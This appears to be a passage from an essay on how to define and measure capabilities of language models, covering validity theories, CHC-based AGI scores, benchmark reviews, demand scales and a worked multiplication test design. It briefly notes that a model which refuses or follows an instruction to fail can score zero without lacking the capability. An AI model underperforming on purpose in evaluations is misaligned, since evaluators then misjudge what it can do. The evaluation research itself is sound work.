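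**Nomological networks.** Cronbach and Meehl held that a construct gets its meaning from its relations to other things in a network. The philosopher Timo Freiesleben defends this view for language models in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*. In his sketch, a system that reasons well should be good at continuing number sequences and at syllogisms, and should tend to have a good working memory. Its reasoning scores should be unrelated to its emotional intelligence. On this view, changing these relations changes what "reasoning" means.

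The psychologist Denny Borsboom objects that a network gives a word a meaning without showing that the word refers to anything. He also doubts that a network can fix a meaning, writing that "few, if any, theoretical terms in psychology can be unambiguously identified in this way." Freiesleben replies that psychologists' networks may be thin because it is hard to get the same people to sit dozens of tests, whereas a researcher can easily give one model many benchmarks. This answers the complaint about ambiguity well, but the complaint about reference less well. Scores on ten tests that all depend on a model's scale will correlate, and they would fit a network that predicted only correlation. Freiesleben accepts that fitting the network does not establish a cause, but argues that a real cause would produce the predicted correlations, so fitting them is at least a minimum requirement.

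**Justified interpretations.** Samuel Messick, in 1989, and later Michael Kane shifted attention from the construct to the conclusions people draw from scores, which is close to how the *Standards* defines validity. The builder has to support the assumptions behind each conclusion and, according to Messick, also consider the consequences of using the scores. Borsboom and others object that validity then covers so much, including ethics, that nobody can say where it is established. Freiesleben adds that an account of inferences does little to explain what reasoning is. Kane partly met this objection by noting that conclusions about theoretical constructs typically need a nomological network beneath them. On that reading, the network defines the construct, and Kane's method provides the argument for a particular use of the scores.

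**Real attributes.** Borsboom's own account, published with two colleagues in 2004, is stricter. A test is a valid measure of an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. To meet this standard, the builder of a reasoning test for a language model would have to find something in the model that is its reasoning ability, and it is unclear what that would be. A defender can point to mechanistic interpretability, a field whose researchers trace a model's behaviour to parts of its internal computation. Freiesleben answers that these researchers have mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as a particular place or landmark, or addition. A comparable finding for reasoning would strengthen Borsboom's position considerably. A defender might also say that, without such findings, people should stop ascribing capabilities to AI systems. Freiesleben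 thinks this goes too far, because talk of capabilities helps people describe and predict what models do.

**Dispositions.** Voudouris and colleagues treat a capability as a disposition, like the fragility of a wine glass. A glass standing untouched on a shelf is fragile because it would probably break if someone struck it hard enough. In the same way, a model's mathematical capability concerns how likely it would be to solve problems of various difficulty, including problems that nobody will ever give it. They write this as

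p(v | π, θ)

where v is the behaviour, π the features of the situation and θ the properties of the system. The account assumes that π and θ together cause the behaviour, but nobody has to know the mechanism inside the system, so it asks for less than Borsboom does. Voudouris and colleagues also distinguish capabilities from propensities. Success at something a system is capable of varies with how hard the task is, while a propensity varies with incentives, such as whether the user gives a moral justification for a harmful request.

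The main difficulty with this account is that nobody yet has a mature theory of which features make problems hard for AI systems. Voudouris and colleagues accept this and reply that finding those features is the scientific work to be done. A builder can take first guesses from, for example, theories of human working memory or measures of complexity from computer science. A wrong guess should also be detectable in the results, because the system's success rate will not change much as the chosen feature varies.

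Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin offer a related definition in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024). Roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed "if it 'tried'". Language models may not try in any ordinary sense, so the paper's main contribution is a version of this definition precise enough to apply to them. The condition matters most when a model refuses a request or follows an instruction to fail. On their definition, a score of zero in such a case is poor evidence that the model lacks the capability.

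A test builder can use more than one of these accounts. Suppose a model does very well on reasoning tests and very badly on working memory tests, a combination that Freiesleben notes some studies have found. If the builder's network links the two abilities, either a test or the network needs correcting. A builder who thinks in terms of dispositions would check whether the model's reasoning gets worse as it has to keep track of more information. A follower of Borsboom would look for a mechanism in the model that serves both abilities, and a follower of Kane would ask whether the mismatch undermines what people want to conclude from the reasoning score. Most builders can start with the network and the disposition, because they can check both using only the model's answers.

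### Borrowing a definition from human psychology

Test builders rarely write a definition from scratch. The most developed source of definitions is the psychology of human intelligence, from which AI researchers most often borrow Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory. CHC grew out of factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few underlying abilities that could explain why scores on many tests rise and fall together. It arranges abilities in three levels. Dozens of narrow abilities, such as induction, are at the bottom. Broad abilities, such as reasoning, memory and processing speed, are in the middle, and a single general factor called *g* is at the top. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes that nearly all major human IQ tests have adopted this approach over the past three decades. Some psychologists criticize the theory, and psychologists also disagree about what *g* is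 and whether it is more than a convenient summary of the correlations between test scores.

Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory gives test builders much of what they need to define a capability. It divides reasoning into narrower abilities that tasks can target, such as induction and deduction. It treats knowledge, reading and memory as separate abilities, so builders know what a reasoning test should try to leave out. It also predicts how scores on different abilities should be related.

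The most prominent use of CHC in AI is a definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) points out that AI researchers had argued over "general intelligence" largely without reference to psychologists' work on it. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. It divides these into ten components adapted from CHC's broad abilities, each worth 10 points, and estimates scores for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

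| Component | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total out of 100** | **27** | **57** |

This definition is stronger for excluding physical skills and specialised know-how that is valuable mainly in a job. Developers often connect a model to a search engine, or give it very long inputs, to make up for what it cannot remember. Hendrycks and colleagues regard these as workarounds that hide a weakness, and they give both models a score of zero for storing new long-term memories. Another test builder could reasonably count the search engine as part of the system and reach a higher score.

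The total depends heavily on the weights. GPT-5 has 29 of the 30 points for knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, but only 28 of the 70 points for everything else. If those three components made up half of the total instead of 30 per cent, the same results would give GPT-5 about 68 instead of 57. Hendrycks and colleagues say that equal weights are one choice among several and recommend reporting all ten scores, because a system with 90 points and no long-term memory would still be badly impaired. They define tasks without fixing a set of questions, and expect people to grade systems themselves, possibly with different results. This keeps the definition from going out of date with any one benchmark, but makes scores harder to reproduce.

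### The dispute over human tests

CHC rests on evidence about people, and researchers disagree about whether test builders should apply it to machines. Tom Sühr, Florian Dorner and colleagues state their position in the title of a 2025 paper: *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*. Freiesleben recommends starting from human theory because CHC is mature and well supported, while no comparable theory of language models exists. He also argues that people who hear that a model "reasons" will understand the word as they do when it describes a person, so a technical definition should stay close to that meaning.

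The two positions are closer than they look, because a theory of human abilities differs from a test for humans. Freiesleben does not think a researcher can simply give a model an established test such as the Wechsler scales or the Stanford-Binet, because many of the conditions that make those tests valid depend on who is taking them. For instance, the questions may have been in the model's training data, and he cites Sühr and colleagues on this danger. He also expects that reasoning may relate to other abilities differently in language models than in people, in which case the network will have to change.

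It is harder to tell whether an item measures the same thing in people and in AI systems. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the approach of Hendrycks and colleagues with a clear standard of comparison, the well-educated adult. But it also lists questions that a century of research on people cannot answer, including whether scores mean the same thing across different kinds of system, and whether memory, tools and instructions are comparable. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues include repeating a short list of digits under working memory. A person has to hold the digits in mind, but a language model usually has them in its input while it writes the answer, so it may succeed by copying them, in which case the item does not test memory.

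CHC's list of abilities is useful for machines even if they work quite differently from people, because a builder can treat each entry as a candidate to define and test. Its claims about how abilities go together come from correlations among people, so they need fresh evidence for every new kind of system. The passing scores and averages of human tests carry over to machines least well.

Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026) borrowed definitions carefully in *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*. They adapted abilities from textbooks and handbooks on human cognition into 14 domains with 91 subskills. They dropped fine motor control, which has no counterpart in a language model's behaviour. They split language into literal meaning and use in context, and kept cultural competence and moral reasoning as separate domains because people now use models in settings where these matter. They also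 wrote rules to stop annotators from confusing the psychological and engineering meanings of terms such as "attention" and "memory". When they sorted 15,934 papers on language models into the domains, six of the 14 appeared in fewer than 2 per cent of papers. Someone who took definitions only from existing AI research would probably overlook those six. They acknowledge that their procedure does not validate the relations they propose between domains.

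### Formal definitions, task analysis and concepts made for AI

Formal theory offers definitions that leave little room for argument about what counts as success. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) separates a model's accuracy, the chance that a single attempt is correct, from its capability, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If p is the chance of success on one attempt and the attempts are independent, the capability on that question is

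1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 5 per cent of the time has an accuracy of 0.05 on it, but its capability over 50 attempts, meaning its chance of succeeding at least once, is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.92. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) instead counts a task as feasible only if the chance of success exceeds zero by a set margin, to exclude lucky guesses. It treats a task as practically impossible if that chance is below about 0.023, or 3/128, because a model that fails all of 128 attempts probably has a true success rate no higher than this.

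The right definition depends on the claim. A customer who asks once cares about the 0.05, while someone worried about a criminal who can try 50 times and recognise a working answer should care about the 0.92. Both formulas specify how much success is enough on a given question, but the definition must also specify which questions call for reasoning, and neither formula does that.

Task analysis identifies the things a system has to do before it can complete a task. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), on models that handle images as well as text, defines capability relative to a stated list of these prerequisites. It compares a model's success when it gets no help, when it is given the correct prerequisites, and when it is given false ones. For example, if a model answers 40 per cent of questions about trends in charts, but 90 per cent when given the correct values from the chart, then 90 per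 cent is the better estimate of its ability to interpret trends and 40 per cent is the better estimate of its ability to use charts. The method depends on a complete list, because a model's trouble with an omitted prerequisite will look like a lack of the capability itself.

Some concepts, such as regurgitation, have no close human counterpart, so researchers have to define them for AI from the start. Salaudeen, Dorner and colleagues are trying to collect such definitions in *AI Construct Lexis*, which is still under development. They want to map the constructs that AI researchers use, the instruments that measure them and the behaviours they predict, and eventually to build a nomological network for AI. Dorner and Sühr belong to the team, so the project may become a test of whether AI-specific definitions can replace human ones.

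### How benchmark makers define their targets

The best evidence on current practice comes from *Measuring what Matters*, a review of 445 benchmarks by Andrew Bean and colleagues. They searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024, for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model", and found 2,189 matches. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, narrowed these to 522. In a trial on 50 papers, the model kept eight of the nine that a human would have kept, and two that a human would have rejected. Twenty-nine experts then read the 522 papers and kept 445. For each benchmark, one expert answered a long questionnaire, and a second sorted the answers into standard categories for the first to check.

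| Part of the benchmark | What the reviewers found |
|---|---|
| Target | Reasoning in 18.5% of benchmarks, alignment in 8.1%, code generation in 5.7% |
| Structure of the target | Several parts in 61.2%, a single whole in 36.5% |
| Definition | 78.2% gave one; of those, 52.2% were widely agreed and 47.8% contested |
| Realism of tasks | Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks; 28.5% used only artificial ones |
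| Source of items | Written by hand in 43.3%, reused from other benchmarks in 42.6%, written by language models in 31.2% |
| Selection of items | 12.3% used only data that was easy to get, and another 27.0% did so in part; 17.1% used random sampling |
| Scoring | 81.3% used exact matching at least in part; 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests |
| Support for claims | 53.4% gave evidence of construct validity, 35.2% compared similar benchmarks and 32.4% gave a human baseline |

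Together, the figures for definitions imply that only about 41 per cent of the benchmarks (0.782 × 0.522) had a widely agreed definition of what they tested. Bean and colleagues cite alignment as an area where contested terms such as "harmlessness" are common.

These percentages are less exact than they look. Two reviewers independently assessed a random sample of 46 papers, and across 30 questions they agreed 68.1 per cent of the time. Bean and colleagues correct this for chance with a statistic called the Brennan-Prediger kappa:

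κ = (P − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Here P is the share of cases in which the reviewers agreed and k is the number of possible answers. A kappa of 0 means the reviewers agreed no more often than they would by answering at random, and 1 means they always agreed. The average kappa was 0.524, which is moderate. The reviewers agreed only 53.7 per cent of the time on whether a paper explicitly defined its target. That was a yes-or-no question, so kappa was (0.537 − 0.5) / 0.5, or about 0.07. They agreed 48.8 per cent of the time on whether the definition was contested, with a kappa of 0.317, and 95.1 per cent of the time on whether the tasks looked, at first sight, like a plausible test of the target.

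The 78.2 and 47.8 per cent figures are therefore rough. The review also covers only conference papers, which leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. It is still strong evidence that definitions are a problem. If two experts read the same paper and cannot agree whether it defines what it measures, other readers will probably struggle too.

### Signs of a bad definition

A test builder can find many faults in a definition before writing any items. One is that the definition excludes nothing. For example, "Reasoning is the ability to solve complex problems" covers working out an answer, remembering it, looking it up and guessing it. Where people disagree about a term, Bean and colleagues suggest also saying what it excludes, such as that repeating a memorised answer is not reasoning. A builder can check for this fault by trying to describe a system that passes the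 test but lacks the capability. If the definition makes this impossible, it is too broad.

Another fault is a definition that only names the test, as when "mathematical ability" means a high score on MATH. No result could then show that the test was a poor measure, and no other test could measure the same ability. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) avoids this by grouping questions by the conditions and operations they involve, so that questions from different benchmarks can belong to the same capability and one benchmark can cover several. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, shows why this is useful. Its creators attribute its difficulty to both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, and Bean and colleagues recommend finding out how much each contributes. They consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics problems but want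 more clarity when people use it to make claims about logical reasoning.

As a last check, the builder writes twenty or thirty short examples, including borderline cases, and asks several experts to sort them separately using only the written definition. Disagreement is more informative than agreement because it shows which cases the definition does not settle. If the experts disagree about a system that reaches the right answer through an invalid step, for example, the builder can add a ruling for that case and test the definition again on new examples.

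## Designing tasks from the definition

Once experts using the written definition sort examples the same way, the test builder can start writing items. The definition then helps mainly by suggesting which task demands to vary. For example, a builder who thinks reasoning depends on keeping track of intermediate results has a reason to vary how many a problem involves. The builder sets a scale for each demand, combines the demands in a grid, and samples items for every cell. The builder also writes down what the theory predicts and what result would count against it.

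Voudouris and colleagues want test builders to fix the difficulty scales before testing any system, because difficulty estimated from models' failures cannot explain why a new model fails. For example, a builder can count the digits in a multiplication problem without running a model, and can write a new problem with one more digit.

They sketch how this would work for arithmetic, where success might depend on the number of steps, the length of the numbers and the complexity of the carrying. An evaluator would vary these while keeping the system the same, and report how the chance of a correct answer changes. A shorter report could give the largest number of steps at which the system still usually succeeds. They call this a toy illustration and report no data. Multiplication is a good case for developing the sketch into a full design because its demands are easy to count and a computer can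 check every answer.

### A grid for multiplication

Suppose the capability is multiplying any two whole numbers exactly, using a procedure that works for every pair. This definition excludes recalling a stored product. It also excludes running code, because the claim is about the language model alone. The model may write out its working.

The first demand is the number of digits. In the method taught in schools, multiplying two numbers of n digits each takes n² single-digit products, so three-digit numbers take 9 and six-digit numbers take 36. The second demand is the number of carries. A carry occurs whenever a step gives ten or more and a digit has to move to the next column. Two problems of the same length can differ greatly in this respect:

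| Problem | Answer | Single-digit products | Carries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 213 × 112 | 23,856 | 9 | 0 |
| 189 × 476 | 89,964 | 9 | 8 |

Both answers have five digits, so the second is no longer to write.

If the builder picked numbers at random, longer problems would also have more carries, and it would be unclear which demand caused the extra errors. The builder can avoid this by setting carries as a share of the single-digit products, say a quarter, a half or three quarters. Crossing these three shares with lengths from two to six digits gives 15 cells.

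There are too few suitable problems to fill a column with no carries. If neither number contains a zero, fewer than 400 pairs of six-digit numbers and only 17 pairs of eight-digit numbers, such as 11,111,121 × 11,111,111, can be multiplied without carrying. Allowing zeros would supply more pairs, but multiplying by zero takes almost no work, so the problems would be easier for a reason other than the lack of carries.

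For each cell, a program draws pairs at random from all those that meet the cell's conditions. Every item uses the same sentence, number format and answer format, so wording cannot explain a difference between cells. The tester also gives the model each item several times because the model's answers vary by chance.

### Predictions written in advance

Suppose the model carries out the school procedure and now and then makes a slip. If every single-digit product and every carry succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, then a problem with s of these steps comes out right with probability

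q^s

This simple version does not count additions that need no carrying. If q is 0.99, the model should get problems like 213 × 112 right 91 per cent of the time (0.99⁹) and problems like 189 × 476 right 84 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁷).

A model that recalls examples it has seen should behave differently. A large collection of web text could easily contain all 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers, but it is unlikely to contain more than a tiny part of the 810 billion pairs of six-digit numbers. The amount of carrying in a problem should make little difference to such a model, since carrying has little to do with how often people have published the answer.

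| Comparison | If the model carries out the procedure | If the model recalls seen examples |
|---|---|---|
| Longer numbers, same share of carries | Accuracy falls gradually, in line with the number of steps | Accuracy collapses once possible problems far outnumber published ones |
| More carries, same length | Accuracy falls | Accuracy stays about the same |
| Products found in printed tables against random ones in the same cell | No difference | Printed ones do better |
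| The same two numbers in reverse order | No difference | One order may do better, if people publish it more often |

It would count against the procedure theory if carries made no difference at lengths where the model gets a good share of problems wrong. This might only mean that the model uses another valid method, such as working out 200 × 476 and subtracting 11 × 476. The builder would have to drop carries from the list of demands but could still claim that the model can multiply. A large advantage for products in printed tables would be more damaging, because the definition excludes recall. Comparing those products with others is only a rough test for contamination, which needs its own checks.

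The builder also uses the predictions to decide how many items to include. The predicted gap between the two three-digit problems is 7 percentage points. With 50 items per cell, the standard error of the gap would be almost that large, so the builder would need about 350 per cell to detect it reliably. This is easy here because a program writes and marks the items. If the model gets nearly everything right, the builder has to add longer numbers until it starts to fail, because without failures the builder cannot tell what the model's success depends on.

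### Scales for items of any kind

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents scales for 18 demands that apply to any text item, including legal questions and chemistry problems, where counting digits doesn't help. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and modelling other people's minds. Five cover knowledge, from everyday facts to natural science. The last two, atypicality and volume, cover how unusual an item is and how long it takes. Both can make an item harder without requiring more ability. A nineteenth measure, unguessability, is the chance that a guess is wrong, which is 75 per cent for a question with four options.

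Each scale has a written rubric that describes levels from 0 to "5 or above" and gives three example items per level. To make levels comparable across scales, Zhou and colleagues set them so that, as a rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(l−1) should be able to solve an item at level l. Nearly everyone can therefore solve level 1, and about one in a thousand can solve level 4. For knowledge, levels 1 to 5 roughly follow the stages of education from elementary school to graduate study.

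The link between demand levels and the share of people who succeed is loose, as an example from Zhou and colleagues shows. In the Sally-Anne story, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look for it. They suggest that answering may require level 4 ability in modelling minds. By the rule of thumb, one person in a thousand should get it right, yet most five-year-olds do.

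People would take too long to rate thousands of items on 18 scales, so Zhou and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o do it. The model received one rubric and one item at a time, reasoned step by step and gave a whole number from 0 to 5. To check the ratings, five members of the team rated 900 items, with three people on each item, and then met to settle their larger disagreements. On an index where 0.7 counts as good agreement, the people averaged 0.83 with one another before the meeting, and GPT-4o averaged 0.86 with their final ratings. All five people had helped write the scales, so the check does not show that outsiders would read the rubrics the same way.

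Zhou and colleagues drew the items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks and kept 16,108 after removing those that looked faulty or that automatic graders could not agree on. They gave these to 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek, whose accuracy ranged from 10 per cent for Babbage-002 to 84 per cent for o1. They estimated a model's ability on each scale as the demand level at which it succeeds half the time, using only items where no other demand was higher. Llama 3.1 405B, a large Meta model, had an estimated ability of 4.3 on natural science knowledge and an average accuracy of 62 per cent on the items used for that estimate. Repeating the hardest of those items 500 times would push the average below 40 per cent but leave the estimate unchanged.

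### How well the scales predict

Zhou and colleagues then used each item's 19 numbers to predict whether a given model would get it right. They trained a separate predictor on each model's results and compared this approach with two others that used the text of the question. One used word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that reflect how people use words, and the other used a small language model with extra training for the task. The table shows each approach's score, averaged over the 15 models with more weight on the more accurate models. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a score of 1 means the predictor always gives a higher probability to an item the model got right than to one it got wrong.

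| Items to predict | Demand scales | Word embeddings | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Tasks left out of training | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| Whole benchmarks left out of training | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |

The scales helped most on unfamiliar material, which is where a theory of demands should help. Training the predictor also took only 4 seconds per model on an ordinary processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics chip for the language model. But 0.747 still leaves many errors, and the drop from familiar tasks to new benchmarks was larger for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The figure fell from 0.853 to 0.710 for o1, but only from 0.882 to 0.826 for GPT-4o. None of the 15 models is newer than early 2025, so the results give little evidence of how well the scales would predict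 the performance of the much stronger models of 2026.

Good prediction supports the scales as a set, but it is weaker evidence that each scale measures the demand it is named after. Zhou and colleagues found that just six of the dimensions predicted about as well as all 19, so it is hard to tell how much each scale contributes. GPT-4o's ratings may also reflect quirks of that model. In the supplement to the *Nature* version, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) add ratings by two other models and compare their scales with rival schemes, one of which rates only general difficulty. If that single rating predicted equally well, the case for 18 separate demands would be much weaker.

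The scales also show which abilities existing benchmarks require, and at what level. One set of questions from a civil service examination is meant to measure logical reasoning, but the questions also require high levels of most other abilities, so a wrong answer could have many causes. Three benchmarks of reasoning about time cover only a narrow range of difficulty, so they can't show the level at which a model starts to fail. *Scales++* (2025) uses similar ratings on 16 dimensions to pick a smaller set of items that is cheaper to run.

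Zhou and colleagues point out that a question made of ten easy additions, marked right only if all ten are correct, is harder than one addition but demands no more skill with numbers. Longer problems in the multiplication grid may also be harder because they are higher on the volume scale, rather than because they demand more skill. The builder can test this by asking the model for 36 separate single-digit products in one reply, marking the reply right only if all are correct, and comparing the result with six-digit multiplication. If the model does much worse on the multiplication, carrying digits and adding up the partial results are causing errors of their own. If it does about equally well on both, most of the effect of length comes from having more chances to slip. The builder has to decide whether the definition of the capability includes working for a long time without a slip.

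### Measurement layouts

A full grid soon becomes impractical because the number of samples needed to cover a space of tasks equally well grows exponentially with the number of dimensions (Burden, 2024, *Evaluating AI Evaluation*). With six levels per demand, three demands make 216 cells, and the 18 demands used by Zhou and colleagues would make about 100 trillion.

Measurement layouts, which John Burden, Konstantinos Voudouris and others proposed in 2023, make better use of limited data. A layout is a model, written before the analysis, of how an item's features and several of the system's capabilities combine to produce success or failure. Bayesian inference is then used to estimate the capability levels that best explain the results. Every item gives some information about several capabilities, so they do not need separate tests.

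Burden illustrates this with mazes, which differ in size and in the obstacles they contain. A system may cope well with one and badly with the other. If it solves large empty mazes but fails small ones with obstacles, size cannot be the problem, and the estimate of its ability to handle obstacles falls. A single failure in a large maze with obstacles could be due to either. Results from many combinations narrow down the explanation, but only among the features the layout includes. If walls of a certain colour confuse the system and the layout ignores colour, the model will attribute the failures to whichever listed feature happens to go with that colour.

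Zhou and colleagues accept that such layouts can explain a system's results, but object that experts have to build the model and label the items by hand for each new field. Their own scales replace much of this work with automatic rating, but they give up the detailed theory of how demands combine, since their predictor learns the combination from the data. Voudouris returned to theory in 2026 with different co-authors and the arithmetic sketch. They suggest that a test could estimate a separate ability for each demand, such as one for handling many steps and another for long numbers.

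### From a claim to test criteria

An evaluator who starts from someone else's claim about a capability can use Epistematics, a procedure proposed in *The Evaluation Trap* (Kalaitzidis, 2026). The evaluator first states the capability as its proponents describe it and identifies the theory of that capability behind the claim. The evaluator then derives from the theory what the system and its surroundings must be like for the claim to be true. Finally, the evaluator checks whether the proposed test could distinguish such a system from one that succeeds in a simpler way. A test fails this check if a system without the required mechanism can pass it, or if a system with the mechanism does not stand out.

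The example here is a 2026 proposal by Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik for AI that keeps learning by itself after release. They suggest testing it by how many trials it needs to learn a new task, compared with people, and by how many hours of exposure it needs to reach a child's level of language. They draw on cybernetics, in which a system learns by acting, seeing the effect and correcting itself. Kalaitzidis argues that a system could do well on the number of trials without any such loop, for instance because its earlier training covered similar tasks. The test derived from the cybernetic definition is to interrupt the feedback and see whether learning suffers, since a system that learns just as fast without feedback wasn't learning from it.

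Dupoux and his co-authors could answer that they are interested in how quickly a system learns, whatever goes on inside it, and that naming cybernetics as an inspiration doesn't bind them to every requirement of the theory. This is a disagreement about what capabilities are, and the dispositional account of Voudouris and colleagues doesn't require identifying an internal mechanism. Interrupting the feedback is useful either way, because a test that cannot separate learning from earlier training mismeasures learning speed too.

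The same procedure suggests another type of test item for multiplication. A model that carries out the procedure must use its intermediate results. The tester can change one digit in the model's written working, ask it to continue, and check whether the final answer is wrong in the place that digit should affect. If the answer is still correct, the model may not have been using its working, or it may have noticed the mistake. The tester can distinguish these cases by checking whether the model corrects the digit as it continues.

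Kalaitzidis says that Epistematics produces "candidate criteria, not validated benchmarks", so someone still has to build the tests and find out whether they behave as predicted. Kalaitzidis also says it should count against Epistematics if ordinary benchmarks predict behaviour in new conditions at least as well as the derived criteria do. The paper audits one proposal and runs no systems, so this comparison has yet to be made.

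### Faults in the grid

Task builders often define difficulty by how people perform. Zhou and colleagues do this explicitly by tying levels to the share of people who could solve an item, and other measures use the time a task takes a skilled person. But the tasks that are hard for models may be different. Burden imagines a chess computer that can defeat the world champion but loses to an amateur. The opponent's rating would then be a poor guide to when the computer wins, even though it predicts results very well for human players.

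A task builder should treat a human-based scale as a hypothesis and test whether a model's success rate falls as the demand rises. In Zhou and colleagues' results, success fell steeply on the scale for attention but much less steeply on the one for knowledge of social science. The human raters also agreed least about social science, at 0.70, so the rubric may partly explain the weaker trend. If a scale doesn't work for a model, the builder should look for another demand and test it on fresh items. Choosing a new scale because it fits the old answers would bring back the circular reasoning that fixing the scales in advance was meant to prevent.

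Convenience samples cause a different problem, because the collector's choices determine which cells contain items. Zhou and colleagues built their set from benchmarks published mostly at 2024 conferences, and kept only tasks that a program could mark. As a result, they had only around 300 items for estimating how well models represent other minds, and few items of any kind reached level 5. They advise caution about the result on modelling minds. For multiplication, a program can fill any cell that has enough possible problems. In a field like law, somebody has to write the missing items, which tend to be the hard and unusual ones that cost the most.

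Demands that rise together are harder to deal with. In Zhou and colleagues' data, the abstraction scale correlated above 0.8 with two other scales. Their rule of keeping an item for a scale only if no other demand is higher helps, but an item at level 4 for both logic and knowledge still passes on both scales, and a model that fails it may lack either. Statistics can separate two demands only if the set includes items that are high on one and low on the other. Such items are easy to write for logic, because a puzzle about which As are Bs and which Bs are Cs can be as hard as the builder likes and still require almost no knowledge. Zhou and colleagues hope that later versions of their set will include more of these items.

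### Tasks too dangerous or too hard to test

A scale can be used to predict results on items that nobody has run. Suppose a model's results on multiplication from two to six digits fit the formula with q at 0.99, and problems have half as many carries as single-digit products. The formula gives 58 per cent accuracy at six digits, and predicts 38 per cent at eight and 11 per cent at twelve. The results up to six digits might fit equally well with a theory that the model works reliably until its written working reaches a certain length, and then loses its place. That theory predicts almost no correct answers at twelve digits. The builder can decide between the two theories by running the longer problems.

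Evaluators can't test a system by having it attack a real power grid, so they have to extrapolate from harmless tasks. Voudouris and colleagues compare this to the way engineers estimate the strength of a material without breaking it. Evaluators might vary the number of linked exploits, the novelty of the weakness and the specialised knowledge required, then extend the performance curve to the demands of a real attack. If a real attack also requires avoiding defenders who respond, and no harmless task includes them, the estimate will be too high. It will be too low if real attackers would have better tools or more attempts than the test allowed.

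An evaluator can test the prediction method within the safe range by hiding the results from the hardest permitted items, predicting them from the easier ones and then checking the predictions. Zhou and colleagues' tests on unseen benchmarks are a weaker check, because those benchmarks were new to the predictor but not harder than the rest. Success makes a prediction one step further up the difficulty scale more credible, but it does not test whether predictions carry over from harmless tasks to dangerous ones.

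Some tasks are too hard to test because no person can write them or check the answers. Zhou and colleagues plan to extend their scales with a second rubric, running from 5 to 10, for items that the first rubric rates "5 or above". For now, the strongest models they tested still succeed fairly often at level 5, so ability estimates above 5 are extrapolated. To fit the curves, they add an artificial point that sets success to zero at level 20 and give it half the total weight. An ability estimate of 6 or 7 therefore depends partly on where they chose to put that point.

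## Ruling out other explanations of a score

Even a carefully designed grid of tasks doesn't settle why a system passed or failed. Psychologists who study animals learned this from Clever Hans, a German horse who in the early 1900s seemed to do arithmetic, read a clock and recognise playing cards, answering each question by tapping a hoof. Some observers suspected his trainer of signalling to him, but Hans could perform when the trainer was absent, and a board that studied him in 1904 concluded that his abilities were genuine.

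The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then tried conditions that should make no difference to a horse that can count. Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or when the questioner's face was hidden from him. He had been using slight changes in the questioner's expression as a cue to stop tapping. Questioners made these changes unconsciously, and Pfungst could not suppress his own. Testing Hans without his trainer had ruled out cheating by the trainer, but not signals that every questioner gave.

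In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that AI testers should borrow methods from researchers who study animals and infants. The first of her six principles is that testers should watch for their own tendency to see human traits in whatever they test. They should also doubt every hypothesis, including their own, and design controls for other strategies that would produce the same behaviour. They should vary the test items, study how the system gets its answers, and distinguish what it can do from how it performs on a particular task. They should also analyse its errors and publish negative results.

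Mitchell's example of the second principle is a 2007 experiment in which infants watched one puppet push a climber up a hill and another push it down. Nearly all the infants then reached for the helper, and the experimenters concluded that infants prefer helpful characters. In 2012, a second group noticed that the climber bounced when it reached the top. When they made it bounce only after being pushed down, the infants preferred the puppet that had pushed it down. When it bounced in both episodes, the infants split evenly. The original study's first author replied in 2015 that changes in the new version might have hidden the climber's goal. A replication across 37 laboratories, published in 2024, found no significant preference. Mitchell considers this kind of exchange essential to science and rare in AI evaluation.

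### Problems the system has seen before

Contamination is an obvious possible explanation for a high score on a published benchmark. Outsiders usually can't search a company's training data, so they have to look for the effects of contamination. The simplest control is to write new items to the same specification. A system that remembers answers should do worse on them.

A model can answer new items of the same kind without having seen them, by piecing together answers from similar questions in its training data. Mitchell cites Subbarao Kambhampati's term for this, "approximate retrieval." To detect it, a tester can change the rules of the task while keeping the required reasoning the same.

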